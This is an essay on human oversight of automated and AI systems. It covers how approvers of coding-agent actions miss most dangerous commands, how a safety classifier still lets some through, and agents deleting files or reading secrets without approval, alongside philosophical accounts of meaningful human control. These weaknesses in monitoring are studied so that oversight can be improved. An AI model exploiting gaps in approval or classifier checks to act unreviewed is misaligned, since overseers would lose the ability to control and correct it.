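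Anthropic, an AI company, ran a test that is closer to the work of approving an agent's actions. According to the technology blog Hyrax, testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 per cent), while an automatic classifier stopped 937. The testers stopped about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain this decline, but it does not explain why testers missed about five in six dangerous commands early on. Anthropic has used such figures to justify replacing most human approvals with the classifier, so an independent repetition of the test would be valuable.

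### Two minutes for each decision

Someone who has to approve 240 proposals in an eight-hour shift has two minutes for each if she takes no breaks. If a proper check takes ten minutes, she can check 48, and the other 192 have to wait or go through unchecked. At the 20 seconds that an Israeli officer described spending on each name from Lavender, she would finish all 240 in 80 minutes.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. By April 2026 the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

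| Share of pull requests with | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Reviewers therefore seem to have done about the same amount of detailed reviewing, even though there was far more code to review. The share of pull requests that no human reviewed rose from 11 to 32 per cent. Because the total number of pull requests had also tripled, the number that no human reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

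A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing to add. The company may also have been reviewing more than it needed to. The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They warn that this measure would not reveal every defect or show whether the code had become harder to maintain. Their evidence comes from a single company that was unusually keen on AI.

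### Approving an agent's steps

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software over many steps, running commands and changing files. Many ask the user for permission before some steps. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents to find out whether people who check an agent's code also check its actions. Checking the code can miss some actions, because an agent may read a password or delete data without leaving any trace in the finished code.

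Of the 203 developers, 64 per cent often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share for each kind ranged from 21 per cent for reading sensitive files to 36 per cent for using the internet or other connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

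Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents weren't more careful either. Of these, 70 per cent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported approving more without close review, for six of the seven kinds of action. These are volunteers' accounts of their own habits, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

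The survey also suggests why people stop checking agents' output. Although 83 per cent of respondents said that agents had reduced their workload, 63 per cent rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding, and 69 per cent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce.

Usage records show a similar pattern. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97 per cent of permission requests. That figure means little by itself, because most of the commands are probably harmless. But the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent submits for approval. The two figures do not measure the same kind of caution, since a developer may reject a plan only because she prefers another design. Still, they show that users are willing to reject a proposal when it is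 large enough to think about.

The Decoder, a news site, reports from Anthropic's data that new users let the agent work without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. After about 750 sessions, that share exceeds 40 per cent. Meanwhile, interruptions by users rise from about 5 to 9 per cent of steps. Experienced users seem to move from being in the loop to being on the loop. This spares them repeated clicking, but they now have to watch for rare faults, as Mackworth's observers did.

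Inattention is only part of the problem, because even an alert user can't judge an effect that the approval request doesn't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review played a part in 105 of 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not give enough information for a sensible decision. Such requests usually show a command but not what it will do to the user's files.

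### Measuring a person's share in the outcome

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to calculate how much a person contributes to the outcome. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If an outcome *Z* can take several values with probabilities *p*, its entropy is

*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

A fair coin has an entropy of 1, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. In the simple case where a machine makes a recommendation *Y* and a person then decides, the person's share is

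share = *H*(*Z*|*Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

Here *H*(*Z*|*Y*) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know the recommendation. The person's share is 0 if the recommendation always predicts the outcome, and 1 if it gives no information about the outcome.

Suppose that a machine recommends "yes" half the time and an operator reverses 5 per cent of its recommendations at random. The final answer is still "yes" half the time, so *H*(*Z*) is 1. Once we know the recommendation, the remaining uncertainty is

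*H*(*Z*|*Y*) = −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29

The operator's share is therefore about 0.29. If she reverses only 1 per cent of the recommendations, it is about 0.08. If she ignores the machine and flips a coin, it is 1, although she is no longer using any judgement. If she reverses every recommendation, it is 0, because anyone who knows the recommendation can again predict the outcome. The model measures how far the outcome varies independently of the machine, and does not measure whether the person decides well.

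Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon whose operator makes the best use of all her information and has the same priorities as the weapon's designers. Her share then depends mainly on how well she and the machine each tell targets from other objects. If the machine is more than twice as good at this as she is, her share falls below 20 per cent. If they are equally good and both accurate, it is between 40 and 60 per cent. A sensible operator defers to a machine that is better than she is, so a low share does not necessarily mean she is careless.

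The model leaves out time, so an approver with two minutes can get the same score as one with two hours. It also counts how often a person changes the outcome but not how much each change matters. An operator who reverses one recommendation in 10,000 scores below 0.002, even if that reversal saves a life. The model is most useful for identifying jobs that make the approver a moral crumple zone. Douer and Meyer warn that falsely calling such a person responsible may expose her to unjustified legal liability.

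### How oversight can excuse a bad system

Governments often respond to concerns about decision software by requiring a person to oversee it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that do so. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

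According to Green, most of the evidence suggests that people can't reliably correct algorithms. They accept bad advice and reject good advice, and neither explanations nor training solves the problem. Green argues that a rule relying on people to correct algorithms makes matters worse, because it reassures the public about software that an agency should not be using and moves the blame from the officials who chose the software to the staff who work with it.

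Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Before sentencing Eric Loomis, a judge had seen his score from COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court knew of doubts about the software's accuracy and fairness but allowed judges to consider the scores if they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because there is no reason to show judges a score that is not allowed to change any sentence, and the doubts about the software still matter if it does.

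Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the companies behind the system also blamed its users. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong about 96 per cent of the time. The investigators should have checked the match, but his department had chosen to give them such an unreliable tool.

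Some regulators try to prevent rubber-stamping by treating a decision as automated if the reviewer rarely disagrees with the machine. Green objects that more disagreement doesn't mean better decisions. American judges, for example, often override software that recommends releasing a defendant before trial, which leads to more people in jail. The random operator in the ResQu example would likewise meet a quota for reversals while making a good machine's results worse.

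Green mentions some contrary evidence. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their software's mistakes, and some experiments have found that people use algorithms better if they make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's. His claim that oversight legitimises bad software is harder to prove than his claim that people oversee it badly. The court rulings and official statements he cites show that authorities appeal to human oversight when they defend an algorithm, but not that they would otherwise have given it up.

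Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it justify in writing why the algorithm suits the task, with evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would review this justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only if it was approved. Green doesn't want the software to decide without people, and this process would give them a form of overall control, since they would decide about the system before anyone had to decide about its individual outputs.

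### What European law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions, such as when someone has explicitly consented, but they can usually still ask for a person to intervene. Green points out that people must then seek help after the decision has already harmed them. The word "solely" also gives organisations an incentive to add a person who merely clicks "yes", although European regulators have said that a token gesture does not count as human involvement.

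The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it information about her creditworthiness. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman might have had no effective protection, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score.

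The test in the judgment therefore depends on how much the score influences the result, not only on who gives the final answer. The judgment sets no numerical threshold, so a court may still have to decide whether a lender that departs from the score in one case out of twenty draws strongly on it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires makers of high-risk systems, which include most credit-scoring software, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under the article, overseers should also stay aware of automation bias, which it mentions by name. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

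Awareness of automation bias is unlikely to be enough, because in research cited by Green the bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to check the machine. Another article of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article limits how many cases an overseer may handle, though a court might find that someone with two minutes for each case lacks the necessary support.

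These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

### Keeping approval for the steps that matter

Supporters of human approval can reply that organisations should ask for it less often. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, propose matching approval to the risk. Software would handle routine work, such as data entry, on its own. In moderately risky work, such as content moderation, it would make suggestions under supervision. In high-risk work, such as robotic surgery, people would make the final decision.

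*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing that already divides an agent's actions in this way. By default, the agent may read logs and edit files in the user's project without asking, but it needs confirmation before it changes other files in the user's home directory or submits a computing job. The designers protect those other files partly because some control what the agent may do, so even a small edit can have large consequences.

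Fewer requests would probably help. In Anthropic's test, people caught more of the dangerous commands before they had seen 50 prompts than afterwards. Developers also seem to want this division, since 65 per cent of those in Wu and colleagues' survey wanted an agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

But the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so rarity alone doesn't make approval reliable. The approver also needs to see what an action would do. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve four risky kinds of action without close review. This may be because careful developers do both, but a list of changes at least gives the approver something to check.

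Someone also has to decide beforehand which steps are serious. Deleting a folder may be harmless until a colleague saves her only copy of a report there. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review of existing systems which found that permission given in advance may not fit a later situation. If an automatic check chooses which steps a person reviews, she won't see the serious ones it misses. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that such a check is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that Anthropic's would still have let through 11 per cent of the dangerous actions in a test, or 116 commands.

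Organisations can also make some steps less serious. If there is a backup, someone can restore a deleted folder the next day. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. But nobody can take back a leaked password or a payment to a fraudster, so a pause for human approval is most worth the delay before steps like these.

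Asking people to approve only exceptional decisions works for a coding agent because few of its steps are both serious and irreversible. It works much less well for a benefits office, where every refusal may leave someone unable to pay the rent. An office that refuses 240 claims a day makes too many high-stakes decisions to protect claimants this way. It has to hire more reviewers, decide fewer claims each day, or show that the software is accurate enough to use without a person checking every result.

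## Control as responsiveness to human reasons

A benefits office that lets software decide claims without checking each one needs some other way to control the decisions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer the main alternative to the ideal of direct control. They set two conditions for meaningful human control:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant human reasons and facts, so it would behave differently if these were different.
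- Tracing: someone can follow what the system does back to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it.

Neither condition requires a person to perform, watch or approve each action.

### Guidance control

Both conditions come from a theory about ordinary human action. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza describe Sally, who is driving a car with a second set of controls for an instructor. She turns right, which is what the instructor wants, so he does nothing. If she had tried to go any other way, he would have turned the car right himself. Sally therefore lacks what Fischer and Ravizza call regulative control, the power to make the car go elsewhere. But she does guide the car to the right, which they call guidance control, and they think this is enough for her to be responsible for the turn.

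Guidance control requires the "mechanism" behind an action (the process that leads to it, such as deliberation or habit) to respond to reasons. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see a person collapse in the street, know that she ought to help, and still be unable to leave the house. Her fear would keep her indoors however good her reason for going out. Someone who merely dislikes the rain would go out to help, because a strong enough reason overcomes the dislike. The mechanism has to respond to enough reasons across a wide enough range of circumstances, but it needn't respond to every reason.

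The mechanism also has to be the person's own. Fischer and Ravizza think people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. They see that their decisions affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for the effects, and they have evidence for both beliefs. A woman who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows she has let chance decide, so she is still responsible for the result. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons well enough, but the mechanism isn't the victim's own because the reasons are someone else's.

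Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven chose this theory partly because it allows people to be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes. Some philosophers think responsibility requires a special human power to escape such causes. On their view, handing a decision to a machine, which lacks this power, might leave no one responsible for the decision.

### Machines and organisations as mechanisms

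Fischer and Ravizza were thinking of processes in one person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to machines and organisations. They draw on philosophers who hold that the mind can extend beyond the head, so that a forgetful man's notebook might serve as his memory. An autonomous system can likewise be part of the mechanism through which people act. A hospital's mechanism for giving drugs would then include its doctors and nurses, the ordering software, the pumps, the training and the rules about who checks what.

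On this view, a process is a person's own because she understands it and accepts that she must answer for it, whether it occurs inside or outside her body. The claim that minds extend beyond the body is controversial, but the account does not need it, because one can ask whether a hospital responds to a doctor's reasons without deciding whether a pump is part of her mind.

The extension creates a difficulty because Sally had the reasons for the turn, steered, and could answer for it, whereas in a hospital these roles may be split. A doctor may have the reasons, a software company may understand the mechanism, and a director may have to answer for the result.

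### Tracking

The philosopher Robert Nozick used the idea of tracking in 1981 to explain knowledge. Suppose a man is watching Federer play Nadal in a Wimbledon final. He goes to make coffee, comes back in time to see Federer win, and switches off the television. But rain had stopped play while he was in the kitchen, and he saw a recording of the previous year's final, which Federer had also won against Nadal. Later that day, Federer wins the real match. The man's belief that Federer is the champion is true and he has good grounds for it, but he doesn't know it, because he would have believed the same if Federer had lost the real match.

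If *A* □→ *B* means "if *A* were the case, *B* would be the case", a person who knows that *P* has a true belief that meets two conditions:

not-*P* □→ she does not believe *P*

*P* □→ she believes *P*

The man in the example fails the upper condition.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track both facts and reasons. If an officer uses a system to find out whether there are children at a target, it has to report children if there are any and none if there are none. It also has to track her moral reasons for or against attacking, so that it would act differently if those reasons were different.

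Their clearest example of failed tracking is a classifier that told wolves from huskies. Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin built it in 2016 and deliberately trained it on photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so it learned to label any animal in snow a wolf. The researchers showed ten of its answers, eight of them correct, to 27 students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten of the students trusted it. After the students saw which parts of each picture had determined the answer, only three still did.

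This classifier gives the right answers as long as wolves appear in snow and huskies don't. But it fails to track, because it would call a husky in the snow a wolf. Benefits software could go wrong in the same way. If fraud happened to be common in one district during the years its training data covers, the software might match the decisions of experienced staff for a while and then refuse honest people who live there. An accuracy figure will not reveal this unless the test includes cases where the usual pattern does not hold.

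Tracking doesn't have to be perfect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that systems based on probabilities can qualify, and leave it to people to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. They add that people can improve tracking without changing the machine. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if it drives in a separate lane with no cyclists.

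A system can also meet both conditions and still do something terrible. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack. The weapon responds to her reasons, and she is plainly responsible for the result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore treat control as necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good.

### Tracing

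The drunk driver's responsibility for hitting a pedestrian traces back to the moment he chose to drink, knowing he would be driving. If someone had secretly put a drug in his tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

When a machine is involved, responsibility usually traces back through several people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an aircraft's collision avoidance system, which pilots normally obey in split-second emergencies. A pilot can't investigate the system while another aircraft is heading towards him, so he has to make sure beforehand that it will let him do what he ought to do. If he fails to check, responsibility for a collision may trace back to that failure. But he also relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if he has done his part, responsibility may trace back to one of them. Designers therefore have a duty to make such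 checks possible.

The tracing condition requires at least one person who is in a position both to understand what the system can do and to see that others may fairly hold them responsible for it. The same person must have both kinds of understanding. For example, the programmers of a weapon may know its limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody then meets the condition, even though everyone means well.

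Making the commander legally responsible wouldn't solve this problem. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, lists what a general would have to consider before sending out an autonomous weapon, including whether civilians are nearby, whether an enemy could take over its software, and whether her staff could switch it off at once. A general who can't judge these things may be legally liable without real control. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, tracing is also meant to ensure that people are able and motivated to prevent harm, which may require better training or a new kind of driving licence.

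### The infusion pump and the driverless metro

Suppose a doctor orders a drug at 5.0 millilitres an hour, but the decimal point is so faint that the nurse reads 50. She enters 50 into an infusion pump, checks the display and presses start. She has all five parts of direct and conscious control, from choosing the rate to being able to stop the pump. Yet the patient would get 50 whether the doctor had ordered 5.0 or 50, so the system fails to track the doctor's reasons. A pump that will not run at dangerous rates would give the nurse a little less direct control but make the hospital more responsive to its doctors' reasons.

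Suppose a metro line runs without drivers. The doors reopen if they meet an obstacle, and no train leaves until they have closed. Sensors stop the trains if someone falls on the track. When the city wants trains to run later for a concert, staff change the timetable and the trains follow it. The operations manager knows from tests that the doors can miss a thin strap, so she has put staff on the busiest platforms. She accepts that she must answer for injuries. Both conditions hold, even though nobody drives the trains or approves their departures.

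The ideal of direct control gives the wrong result in both cases, because the pump meets it and the metro does not. The metro is acceptable only if the sensors and the manager are as good as I have supposed, and someone would have to check this for any actual line.

### Near and distant reasons

A passenger may want a car to turn right, get her home and obey the law, and these reasons can conflict. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) arrange reasons on a "proximity scale" according to how closely they influence what a system does. Distant reasons are usually earlier and more complex, and affect the system's behaviour through nearer ones.

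| Distance from the action | Example | Who usually has the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Very near | Steer right | Driver |
| Near | Leave the motorway | Driver |
| Further | Get home safely | Driver or passenger |
| Distant | Obey traffic law and help the injured | Legislators and society |

Only the order of the reasons matters. A 14-minute radio delay postpones everything a vehicle on Mars does in response to people on Earth, but it doesn't change which of their reasons are nearer to its actions.

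The scale builds on the work of the traffic psychologist John Michon, who in 1985 divided driving into planning a trip, manoeuvring in traffic and operating the car. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio worry that on his model, someone might count as in control just because a car follows her general plan, even if she has no idea how it does so. They add reasons beyond the driver's own plans, such as laws and social norms.

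Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to dual-mode cars, which switch between a human driver and a computer. In 2016 a driver died when his Tesla failed to recognise a lorry. He could have braked at any moment and the car would have responded, so it tracked his nearest reasons. But it did not track his wish to arrive safely, because it neither detected the lorry nor slowed to a stop when he ignored its warnings. They conclude that more automation can sometimes increase human control, which is nearly the opposite of what the ideal of direct control implies.

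As an illustration, they suggest two rules for a future car:

1. Respond to a near reason if and only if it does not conflict with a more distant one.
2. Respond to the nearest reason that rule 1 allows.

In one thought experiment, Lucy is driving home manually in thick fog. Her car swerves gently around a wreck she hasn't seen, because hitting it would conflict with her plan to get home safely. Her neighbour John reaches the same wreck with the computer driving. He knows he should stop and help, but he is tired and presses the accelerator. The car disconnects the pedals and steering wheel, pulls over, calls the emergency services and tells him to put on his safety vest.

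Lucy would probably be grateful for what her car did. John has lost control of his, at least for the moment, and the car is tracking the legislator's reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio don't necessarily recommend such a car, and say that other rules could give more weight to a driver's freedom. Their two rules seem too simple, because the most distant reasons are also the vaguest. Almost any trip conflicts in some way with reducing road deaths, so someone has to decide when that aim overrides the driver. In practice, this may be the company that writes the software.

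### Whose reasons count

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons a system responds to be human and relevant. They suggest that a self-driving car should follow traffic law and some unwritten customs of the road, but possibly not one driver's peculiar interpretation of them. This leaves many disagreements unresolved. A driver may want to go faster, the maker may want a smooth ride that reviewers will praise, and a legislator may want slow traffic near schools.

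If tracking anybody's reasons were enough for control, almost every working machine would qualify. As with delegation, we learn more by specifying who has control and in what respect. John's car, for example, is under the legislator's control when it stops at an accident and under John's when it chooses a route home. The account can describe this division but can't settle whether it is fair, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that reasonable people may disagree about that. A defender of direct control can more easily answer that the person at the wheel decides, but that answer ignores everyone the car might hit.

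The word "reasons" is ambiguous. Veluwenkamp (2022) distinguishes motivating reasons, which are the beliefs and desires that lead someone to act, from normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain, her belief is a motivating reason, but if the sky stays clear, she had no normative reason to take it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio mostly write about intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that tracking has to concern normative reasons, since an addict acts on motivating reasons but lacks control because she can't respond to the good reasons for stopping.

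This reading leads to a further problem. On some moral theories, such as classical utilitarianism, everyone has the same reason to bring about the best result. No reasons then belong to the operator rather than the designer, so finding out which reasons a system tracks can't show who is responsible for it. Veluwenkamp sees three ways out:

- Reject moral theories on which everyone shares the same reasons.
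- Return to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone, and give up the support of theories like Fischer and Ravizza's.
- Let tracing alone determine who is responsible, and use tracking only to judge how the system behaves.

He prefers to rely on tracing alone. This seems sensible, but it changes the verdict on the commander who uses an unlawful weapon. Her weapon tracks her motives and doesn't respond to the good reasons against attacking, so on Veluwenkamp's reading it fails the tracking condition and isn't under meaningful human control. That sounds odd, since the weapon does exactly what she wants. She would still be responsible, though, because its behavior can be traced to her.

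### Choices made long before

The philosopher Manuel Vargas criticizes tracing in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005). He describes Jeff, a manager who dismisses some employees in a rude and hurtful way. Rudeness now comes naturally to Jeff, who deliberately made himself into a jerk at 15 because he thought it would make him popular with girls. Jeff seems blameworthy for how he treats his employees, but at 15 he could hardly have foreseen the dismissals, so his responsibility doesn't seem to trace back to that choice.

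Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in 2009 that Jeff only had to foresee that he would treat people badly, not whom he would hurt or how. The same reply helps with Matthias's learning lift, whose makers could expect long waits without knowing who would be late. It works less well for an engineer who chooses training data for a camera system that another company puts into a drone ten years later. She may not have been able to foresee even the general kind of harm.

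Vargas's objection is less of a problem for tracing as a requirement for design. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want someone to understand the system while people are building and using it. If the engineer couldn't foresee the drone, the company that builds it has to find out what her system can do. If nobody can, the drone fails the condition and the company has a reason not to use it. The requirement would not settle who is to blame if the company used the drone anyway, but it might prevent the harm.

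### What the phrase leaves open

Each word in "meaningful human control" can mean several things. "Meaningful" usually describes the control, but it could also limit who is able to exercise it. For example, a healthy, intelligent adult with no medical training can't meaningfully control software that reads X-rays. Some people would also apply the word to what is at stake, and would not let machines make any decisions about what is good or beautiful.

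"Human" might refer to a designer, an operator, a government or the person the machine affects. It might also describe a way of making decisions. A machine that responded to moral reasons as people do could meet the tracking condition even if nobody was involved in a particular decision, though the tracing condition would still require someone who understood the machine. "Control" might be over the training data, the information a system receives, its results or where people may use it.

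People affected by the machine get the least attention in this account. A cyclist at a junction often tries to catch a driver's eye before crossing. She can't do this with a driverless car, so she loses some control over her own safety even if the car tracks every relevant reason and its makers understand it perfectly. Someone could add her reasons to those the car must track, for instance by having it signal that it has detected her. But she would need to know what the signal meant, and neither condition requires anyone to tell her.

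### When nobody can stop the machine

Sally had guidance control even though the instructor would have overruled her. A theory built on her example might therefore be satisfied by a machine that nobody can stop. Suppose an army launches a drone that can't receive signals. The drone tracks the reasons the army's officers had at take-off, and the officers understand both the drone and their responsibility for it. In 2014, Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio doubted that a leader controls drones that nobody can shut down, but the 2018 conditions don't include a way to stop the machine.

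The tracking condition can answer most of this worry if we apply it to the whole flight. A ceasefire an hour after launch would give the officers a strong reason to call off the attack. The drone would continue, so it fails to track their reasons. If reasons may change during a task, the system needs a way to receive the new ones, though a drone whose flight lasts ten seconds may not need one.

John's car is a harder case, since it receives his command perfectly well and overrules it for the sake of a more distant reason. If its software has misjudged the situation, perhaps because it has mistaken a parked van for an accident, he can do nothing about it. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, deal with this by requiring reasonable ways to overrule a machine. They hold that, for each person involved,

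responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

A person should be responsible only for what she has the authority to control, and should have authority only over what she is able to control. A driver may have the authority to take the wheel, but if the car warns her at the last second, she is unable to use it, and it would be wrong to hold her fully responsible. This rule would protect people from becoming moral crumple zones, blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. It restores one part of the ideal of direct control, the power to correct an action, without requiring a person to perform the action herself.

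### From conditions to designs

The power to overrule a machine belongs to one of four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derive from tracking and tracing. They apply them to self-driving cars and to software that scores job applicants' video interviews:

| Property | Self-driving car | Hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Limits that cover what a system ought to do as well as what it can do | Designers state how safety, travel time and older people's independence matter | The employer states aims such as reducing discrimination |
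| Compatible models of the task in people and software | Driver and software don't each treat the other as the one in control | Employer, applicants and software use the same meaning of "teamwork" |
| Ability and authority that match responsibility | The driver gets a warning in time to act | The manager assesses applicants before signing off |
| Links between people's decisions and the system's actions | Records connect a manoeuvre to the design choices behind it | Records show who set the pass mark |

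The links have to work in both directions. A manager who sets the pass mark should know at the time that she is responsible for its effects, and an investigator should later be able to trace an applicant's rejection back to her decision. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may require more than the original tracing condition. They also admit that the moral limits of a system will stay unclear, because people disagree about values and can't easily express them in numbers.

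*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) reviews other researchers' attempts to measure control, including a model that scores how far each person connected with a self-driving car can exercise meaningful control. Such a score could help compare designs, but someone still has to decide how high it must be. Calvert complains that interpretations of the concept have diverged. For example, a proposed framework for autonomous weapons concentrates on the operator and leaves out others who influence the weapon, such as legislators. A maker could therefore meet one version of the requirement and fail another, which will be a problem for any regulator who wants to write it into law.

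### Feeling in control

If people control a machine through their reasons, one might expect them to feel in control when it does what they intend, even if it ignores some of their commands. In the master's thesis *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control*, Tiebosch (2024) argues that experiments on the sense of agency support this. In a 2015 experiment, Wen and colleagues asked people to move a dot on a screen by pressing keys. Computer assistance improved performance on the task, and participants generally felt more in control of the dot, even though the computer skipped many of their commands.

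Tiebosch connects this result with the proximity scale, because the computer sacrificed near reasons for a more distant one. He also cites a study of remotely operated construction machines, in which operators' sense of agency fell sharply when the automation pursued the goal in its own way instead of helping with the movement they had chosen. On his reading, the automation overrode near reasons that didn't conflict with the goal, which Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's rules forbid. Berberian's aircraft experiment seems to count against him, since participants felt less in control as automation increased. Tiebosch replies that the automation also took away their chance to make decisions.

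Tiebosch recommends designing machines that maintain or strengthen the operator's sense of agency, partly because people who feel involved may stay more alert and be more prepared to take over. That is a good practical reason, but the experiments are weaker support for the account. Participants felt more in control of the dot when the computer was discarding their commands, which could equally mean that the feeling is a poor guide to control. In a virtual reality experiment he also cites, people felt more in control of an object when researchers hid half of the error in their movements. A machine that hid its operator's mistakes might produce the same feeling and leave her less able to correct them. Designers who measure the sense of agency should therefore also test whether operators notice when something goes wrong.
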